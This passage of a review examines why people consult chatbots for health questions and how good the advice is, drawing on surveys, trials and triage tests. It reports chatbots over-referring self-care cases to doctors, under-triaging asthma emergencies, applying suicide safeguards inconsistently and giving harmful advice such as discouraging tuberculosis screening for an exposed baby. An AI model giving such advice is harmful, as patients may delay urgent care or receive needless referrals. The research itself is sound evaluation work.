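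Many health conversations with general-purpose chatbots are very short. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) extracted 11,000 English-language health conversations from public collections of chatbot use. Users sent only one message in 55% of them and two in another 18%. The average message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their problem. In mental health conversations, though, people often explained what was troubling them.

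By contrast, one of the symptom checkers described earlier had users answer about 43 questions before it gave a result. Chatbot users can get an answer first and then decide whether to continue. But the logs don't show why people stopped after one message. Some had presumably learned what they wanted, and others may have given up.

### The reasons users give

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether they ever used AI chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons. Kikuchi and colleagues define chatbot health users as the 34% who named at least one reason. Dividing the percentage of all adults who named a given reason by 34% gives the approximate share of these users who named it.

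| Reason | Share of US adults | Share of chatbot health users |
|---|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% | 82% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% | 74% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22% | 65% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% | 65% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% | 65% |
| To understand lab results | 20% | 59% |
| To ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing | 18% | 53% |
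| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 44% |

Speed was also the top reason in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past year, 65% said a major reason was to get quick information or support, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, and 36% felt more comfortable looking it up privately.

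The Pew and KFF surveys measured different things about cost. Low cost was a reason for about 65% of users in the Pew survey, while 19% of users in the KFF poll said being unable to afford a health professional was a major reason. These results are compatible, since many people like a service because it is free, even if they could pay for a doctor. Having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18% of users in the KFF poll.

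These obstacles matter much more to some groups. Among users under 30, 38% named trouble getting care as a major reason and 29% named its cost. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% named cost. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. So cost and access probably explain why some people rely on chatbots, but not why so many use them.

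OpenAI's evidence on rural areas is also limited. In late 2025, people in places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital sent ChatGPT over 580,000 healthcare messages a week. That is small compared with the 40 million a week that Americans later sent about other people's healthcare alone.

Many users also see a doctor. Those who read about a diagnosis or lab results have usually already had a doctor involved. In the KFF poll, 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a professional, compared with 42% of those who asked about their mental health. The chatbot didn't necessarily prompt these follow-ups, since some people may already have booked an appointment.

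About half of users in the Pew survey ask chatbots about things they are uncomfortable discussing. In the Dutch experiment by Beets and colleagues, however, making a topic more sensitive hardly changed people's intention to use a chatbot. Both results can be true if people who ask about embarrassing subjects also ask about ordinary ones. A survey of why people use chatbots doesn't measure how much less they would use them without a particular reason.

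These reasons explain why someone might ask a machine before a doctor better than they explain why someone would choose ChatGPT over a symptom checker. The symptom checker Ada is also free to try, available at night and private enough for an embarrassing symptom. A general-purpose chatbot can do more than a symptom checker to explain lab results, treatments and an existing diagnosis.

Most users think the answers help. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 47% found them extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. In the 2022 German survey, 41% of symptom checker users considered those tools useful. The scales differ too much for a strict comparison, and people who found a chatbot useless may have stopped using it. Users can also find an incorrect answer helpful, so the next section covers whether the answers are correct.

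### Chatbots and search engines

Before ChatGPT, many people typed their health questions into Google, and search engines were still used far more than LLMs for this in early 2024. For *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (2025), Mendel, Singh and colleagues surveyed 2,002 Americans through Prolific in February 2024. Of the respondents, 1,913 (96%) had used a search engine for a health question and 642 (32%) had used an LLM. The researchers then questioned 281 people who had used both, and 62% of them usually took a health question to a search engine first, while 14% went first to an LLM.

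Most of the ratings these 281 people gave do not suggest that chatbots were winning on quality:

- They found LLMs less useful than search engines for health questions.
- They trusted the two about equally and found them about equally easy to use.
- They thought LLMs were less biased and served advertisers less.
- Answers from LLMs caused them fewer negative feelings.

Davis's technology acceptance model explains adoption by how useful and how easy to use people believe a technology is. At that time, people did not believe chatbots were more useful or easier to use than search, so the model would have given little reason to expect the growth that followed.

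*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 Prolific members in several countries about the online sources they had used for health in the past year. Of these, 98% had used search engines, 68% health websites, 21% LLM chatbots and 18% health apps, such as diagnosis tools. Chatbots were only slightly ahead of dedicated apps, but the app category was broad, and more than a third of app users had looked for fitness information. Only six people had used an app to diagnose themselves, compared with 13 who had used a chatbot.

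Far more people in the sample (77%) had used ChatGPT for some purpose in the past year. Most of its users had therefore not yet consulted a chatbot about their health, but they already had an account and knew how to use ChatGPT. Dedicated health apps had no comparable group who could start using them without installing anything. Among people who had not used ChatGPT at all, the most common reason was having no need for it (34 people), while 11 said they didn't trust AI.

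Yun and Bickmore found that people trusted every source about equally, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. But only 48% of chatbot users had followed a chatbot's advice, compared with 63% for search engines and 65% for health websites. Only 19% had checked a chatbot's information against another source, compared with 49% for search engines.

The researchers interpret both results as caution about chatbots. Caution may explain why people didn't follow the advice, but it hardly explains why they didn't check it. People may have asked chatbots about less important matters, or may only have been trying them out, with no plan to act on the answer. With only 63 chatbot users, the share who followed the advice could also plausibly be from 36% to 60%.

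Interviews give a better idea of how people combine the two. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025), researchers watched 27 people look up whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, then a question of their own. Each person used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, while thinking aloud.

Twenty-three of the 27 participants liked ChatGPT's speed or the way it organised an answer, including some who doubted its accuracy. Two-thirds were concerned that it didn't cite its sources. One participant was "still skeptical 100%" but thought the summary was good and planned to look for an academic article next. Others used the answer to find better words for a Google search, or planned to take a summary to their doctor. Participants checked answers more carefully when the problem was serious.

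Wardle and colleagues conclude that usefulness can matter more than trust, particularly when people intend to check the answer later. This would help explain why people use chatbots heavily despite the mild aversion to AI found in experiments. People need to trust a source less when they use it as a starting point than when they rely on it for a final answer. Checking answers later is also consistent with Rock Health's surveys, in which chatbots gained many users while other digital sources lost none.

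The study has clear limits. The researchers recruited acquaintances and people they met locally in the north-eastern US, ten of whom had never used an LLM, and asked everyone to try ChatGPT. Participants may have acted differently at home from how they said they would. Chatbots have also become better at searching the web and linking to sources since the interviews in 2024, so fewer people might object on those grounds today.

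### Older adults and health literacy

People over 50 have more health problems than younger adults but, according to national surveys, use chatbots less. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) found much higher use in a survey of 574 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once, including 17% who did so often.

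National figures from the Pew survey are much lower, with 32% of people aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 and over using chatbots for health. Reading Turchioe and colleagues recruited through Prolific, and 93% of their participants used the internet more than once a day. Nearly two-thirds were in their fifties. The researchers contrast their result with the 33% they cite from the survey by Mendel and colleagues, whose participants were 39 on average. But Mendel and colleagues collected their data almost two years before the newer survey came out, so growth in ChatGPT use explains the difference better than age does.

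Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. In the sample, 79% of the 112 people with inadequate health literacy had used ChatGPT for medical information, compared with 60% of the others. After adjustment for education, age and other characteristics, their odds of having used it were 2.36 times those of the others (confidence interval 1.30 to 4.52).

People who find medical information hardest to understand may use ChatGPT because it explains things in plain language and can try again if they don't understand, but the survey can't establish their reasons. They may also be the least able to notice a mistake. The survey also found a seemingly opposite pattern by education. The odds of using ChatGPT were 2.57 times as high for people with graduate degrees as for people with a high school education or less. Education may make people more comfortable with the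 technology, while difficulty with health information gives them more reason to use it.

### Privacy concern and use

Many people share medical information with chatbots despite worrying about its privacy. In the KFF poll, 41% of those who used AI for health information, or 13% of all US adults, had uploaded medical information such as a test result or a doctor's notes. Of those who had, 65% (about 8% of all adults) were concerned about the privacy of what they shared.

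Concern may still keep some people from sharing. Among the public as a whole, 77% were concerned, which implies about 79% among those who had not uploaded anything, 14 points higher than among those who had. Kikuchi and colleagues found that people who use chatbots for health were also divided: 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. Those in the last group still use chatbots, perhaps for general questions that reveal little.

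In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health at least once a month, to explore how they reconciled this use with their worries. Thirteen feared that employers, insurers or others might get hold of their conversations. About half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

Ten of the 21 took precautions. Some left out names and dates, and one woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old character so that she could discuss her own problems at a distance. The other eleven did nothing. Seven of them accepted that there might be some harm but cared more about immediate relief, and five thought that protecting their data was pointless. (Some gave more than one reason.)

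Seven participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, or similar health rules protected their conversations. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but it does not cover most chatbot services. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Some people may therefore use chatbots more freely than they would if they knew the rules.

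These interviews left out anyone who avoided chatbots entirely because of privacy concerns, and the researchers did not collect logs to check what participants had shared. Yun and Bickmore's survey included non-users, and only four people gave ethical or privacy issues as a reason for not using ChatGPT, though the question covered all uses, not just health.

Most health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside the original ChatGPT Health space, despite its extra privacy protection. Some users may have overlooked the difference, or thought that everyday questions, such as what to eat for dinner, didn't need the protection. Under the July design, OpenAI does not train its models on connected medical records or on conversations that use them. The user's ordinary ChatGPT settings apply to all other health conversations.

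## Whether acceptance follows the quality of the advice

Only 5% of the Americans who used chatbots for health told Pew that the answers were unhelpful. That would be good evidence that the answers were sound if people could tell sound medical advice from unsound advice. Some researchers have graded the advice, and others have recorded what people decided after reading it. Far fewer have studied whether the advice changed anyone's health.

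### Trust in accurate and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people accurate and inaccurate answers from the same LLM. (NEJM AI published the study a year later as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four doctors then judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as accurate if nobody said no and at most two said maybe. By this standard, 84 answers were accurate and 66 were not.

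The researchers picked 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
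| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| How well participants understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Trust was only 0.20 points lower for the less accurate AI answers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. That difference could easily be due to chance, judging by the significance test for the larger gap between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers.

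Participants could judge how clear an answer was, but the inaccurate AI answers were about as clear as the accurate ones. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might, with no guarantee, and a reader without medical training has little reason to doubt that. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube.

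However, an answer could be labeled "inaccurate" with three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes", so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The four doctors also knew they were grading an AI's answers. Six other doctors who graded the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and those from HealthTap, so participants who preferred the AI's answers were not necessarily making a mistake.

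GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer medical errors. They also write better, so their remaining errors are probably no easier to spot.

### What people decide after consulting a chatbot

Shekar and colleagues gave every participant a finished answer, but a chatbot user first has to describe the problem. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people who matched the UK adult population demographically. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some consulted an LLM, while a control group used their usual resources, such as a search engine, the NHS website or their own experience.

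The trial tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. All three came out in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) gives the main results.

| Task | Models given the scenario directly | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Choosing the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

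People who used an LLM did no better than the control group. In identifying the condition, nearly all of the failure came from the interaction between the person and the model. In deciding what to do, the models were wrong in 44% of cases even when given all the facts, and the error rate was 12 percentage points higher when people used them to decide.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. Users left out details or got them wrong, and the models often mixed good and bad recommendations. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. One participant given the brain bleed scenario reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model advised going to hospital. Another listed the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model suggested lying down in a dark room.

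Real patients might do better than this because someone with a stiff neck can answer a question about it, while a participant could only look back at the text. They might also do worse, because the symptoms that mattered had already been picked out for participants, which nobody does for a person who is ill at home.

*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the trial used an older ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. More medical knowledge alone would not close the larger gap, because the models already recognised 94.9% of the conditions. They would need to get more of the relevant facts from users.

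In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to ask about a person's circumstances, and compared it with the ordinary version. In a blinded test, 130 Americans discussed a health question of their own with both, and rated the version that asked more questions as more helpful and better suited to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, although users of symptom checkers often complain about long questionnaires. But the researchers measured satisfaction, which the experiment with GPT-3 suggests is a poor guide to accuracy.

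Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from chatbots is "substantially better than nothing". The British trial doesn't contradict him, because its control group could search the internet.

### Do symptom checkers give better advice?

A dedicated tool might be worth the extra effort to find if its advice were clearly better than a general-purpose chatbot's. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well symptom checkers, LLMs and laypeople judged the urgency of a case. Individual symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% correct, LLMs ranged from 58% to 76%, and the average for laypeople without help ranged from 47% to 62%. The review covered older LLMs, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

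| Correct advice for the case | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| A doctor, but not urgently | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The LLMs' 94.1% overstates how well they did, because they came fairly close to telling everyone without an emergency to see a doctor. A program that always did so would score 100% in the middle row and zero for self-care. Symptom checkers recognised more of the cases in which people could stay at home, but still fewer than half. Most of the studies used invented, clear-cut cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

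The choice of product can matter more than whether it is a dedicated health tool or a general-purpose chatbot. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* tested four tools on 37 emergency department patients. Ada's advice was unsafe for 5 of them, WebMD's for 7, and ChatGPT's for 8 with GPT-4 and 15 with the older GPT-3.5. With so few patients, the difference between Ada and GPT-4 could be due to chance. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small comparison of NHS 111 online with ChatGPT and Gemini, found that NHS 111 missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, for which it offered a call with a nurse. Both chatbots identified all five but were too cautious about a kidney infection.

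These comparisons measure the tools' accuracy, whereas Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what people decided in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. In March 2024, 600 adults in Germany each read one of 27 cases written by patients and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They chose again after seeing advice from either Ada or ChatGPT.

The share of correct decisions in the Ada group rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after people saw its advice, while in the ChatGPT group it stayed about the same (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Ada's advantage came from cases that needed only self-care, where correct decisions rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada but fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. Both groups recognised more emergencies after seeing the advice, but each had only about 22 people with an emergency case, too few to rule out chance.

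The researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the result, so poor communication can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help here, though it might in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Participants also didn't have to install Ada or answer its questions, which removed its main practical disadvantage.

Most participants who first chose correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer (21 of 29 with Ada and 22 of 36 with ChatGPT). They may not have recognised the advice as wrong, because most people kept their first choice whatever advice they saw (73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT). Having an opinion beforehand may protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them less likely to accept good advice.

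The paper's figures for people who corrected a wrong choice after seeing good advice are unusable. It reports 170 such people in the Ada group, but only about 141 in that group had initially chosen wrongly.

In interviews with 24 other people, some trusted Ada because it was an approved medical device with a medical database, and doubted ChatGPT because its sources were too general. That argument is reasonable, although approval doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. Others trusted ChatGPT because it answered like a person, but a friendly tone isn't evidence that an answer is right.

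### Testing ChatGPT Health on emergencies

Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, independent researchers Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. The main result was that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to an emergency department.

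The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 responses. The pooled rate would be 17%, so the 52% can't be taken as the rate for emergencies in general. The asthma result is still worrying, because ChatGPT Health noted a warning sign of failing breathing in its explanations and then played it down.

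It made the opposite mistake with minor problems, recommending more care than necessary in 65% of responses, although it never sent these patients to an emergency department. Its suicide safeguards were inconsistent. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal laboratory results.

The test required a single letter as an answer and did not allow follow-up questions, which is not how people use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these restrictions affected the results. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25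 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

The original emergency cases showed the opposite pattern. Six models under-triaged 17% of them when they answered with a letter, but 50% when patients wrote in their own style and the models replied in prose. All the prose errors were advice to get care the same day, which the four-level scale counts as too slow. Many replies also told the patient to go to an emergency department if certain signs were present. This could be safe for someone who checks for the signs but dangerous for someone who doesn't, and a test without a patient can't show which would happen.

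Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. The response rated the case as less urgent than it was 4 times for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 times for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 times for Grok 4.1.

### Grading real conversations

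Patients rarely write as neatly as the cases in these tests. In their October 2026 study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used another LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to grade ChatGPT's replies to real users in 15,555 health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For each reply, Gemini rated how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the reply included adequate safeguards, then gave a safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high risk.

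The most common score was 7, the safest, but the share of conversations that were high risk ranged from 21% in Nigeria to 26% in Pakistan. The share was 8% to 12% for general information, but 33% to 40% for questions about symptoms and 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition, the subjects on which people most need good advice. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 and no proper referral to a professional in 56. Some had both problems. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

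For 5,657 conversations, the grader also saw health details from the user's earlier chats. It then rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as high risk. Advice to lift heavy weights, for example, suits most healthy adults but could injure someone recovering from surgery. The woman taking apixaban would face the same problem if she had mentioned the drug in an earlier chat and ChatGPT's answer about ibuprofen didn't take it into account.

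The share of conversations flagged as high risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell partway back in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The scoring method may explain some of the rise, because longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. If each reply had a 5% chance of being high risk, a conversation with five replies would have a 23% chance of being flagged. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations with newer models as a possible cause of the rise.

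An LLM's rating also can't replace a clinician's. Reading the flagged conversations helps catch false alarms, but not unsafe replies that the grader missed. The chat histories don't show whether users followed the advice or came to harm.

### What happened when patients took the advice to a doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, run with a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025, that followed patients from chatbot use to their consultations. Patients who booked online with participating doctors had a 50% chance of receiving a link to an LLM chatbot adapted for health. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to the same doctors by patients who did and did not receive the link. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had received a link.

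Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a cause, and another 12% asked about treatment. The chatbot often raised subjects that patients had not. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 59% of its replies, usually with a warning. It added a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

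Patients' care changed in the same direction. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effects on them were about six times as large, with the prescription share falling by 27 points and the test share rising by 16. The effects were concentrated in visits to doctors who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge.

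It is unclear whether this was an improvement. Chinese hospitals overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, a result of borderline statistical significance. They may have recovered faster, gone elsewhere or felt less need for a second visit. Total spending did not change detectably.

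The chatbot's caution may reflect its developers' fear of liability as much as medical evidence. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' first messages to six other LLMs, all of which recommended tests far more freely than medicines. But when the LLMs mentioned medicines, they recommended them without a caution between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. Medical evidence alone can't explain such different answers to the same patients, so the advice a patient takes to the doctor depends partly on which company built the chatbot.

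Access to the chatbot also seems to have made patients more critical of their doctors. Patients with access said they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered the survey and some of these differences were imprecisely estimated. Doctors found patients with access clearer about their symptoms and easier to talk to, but less likely to follow instructions.
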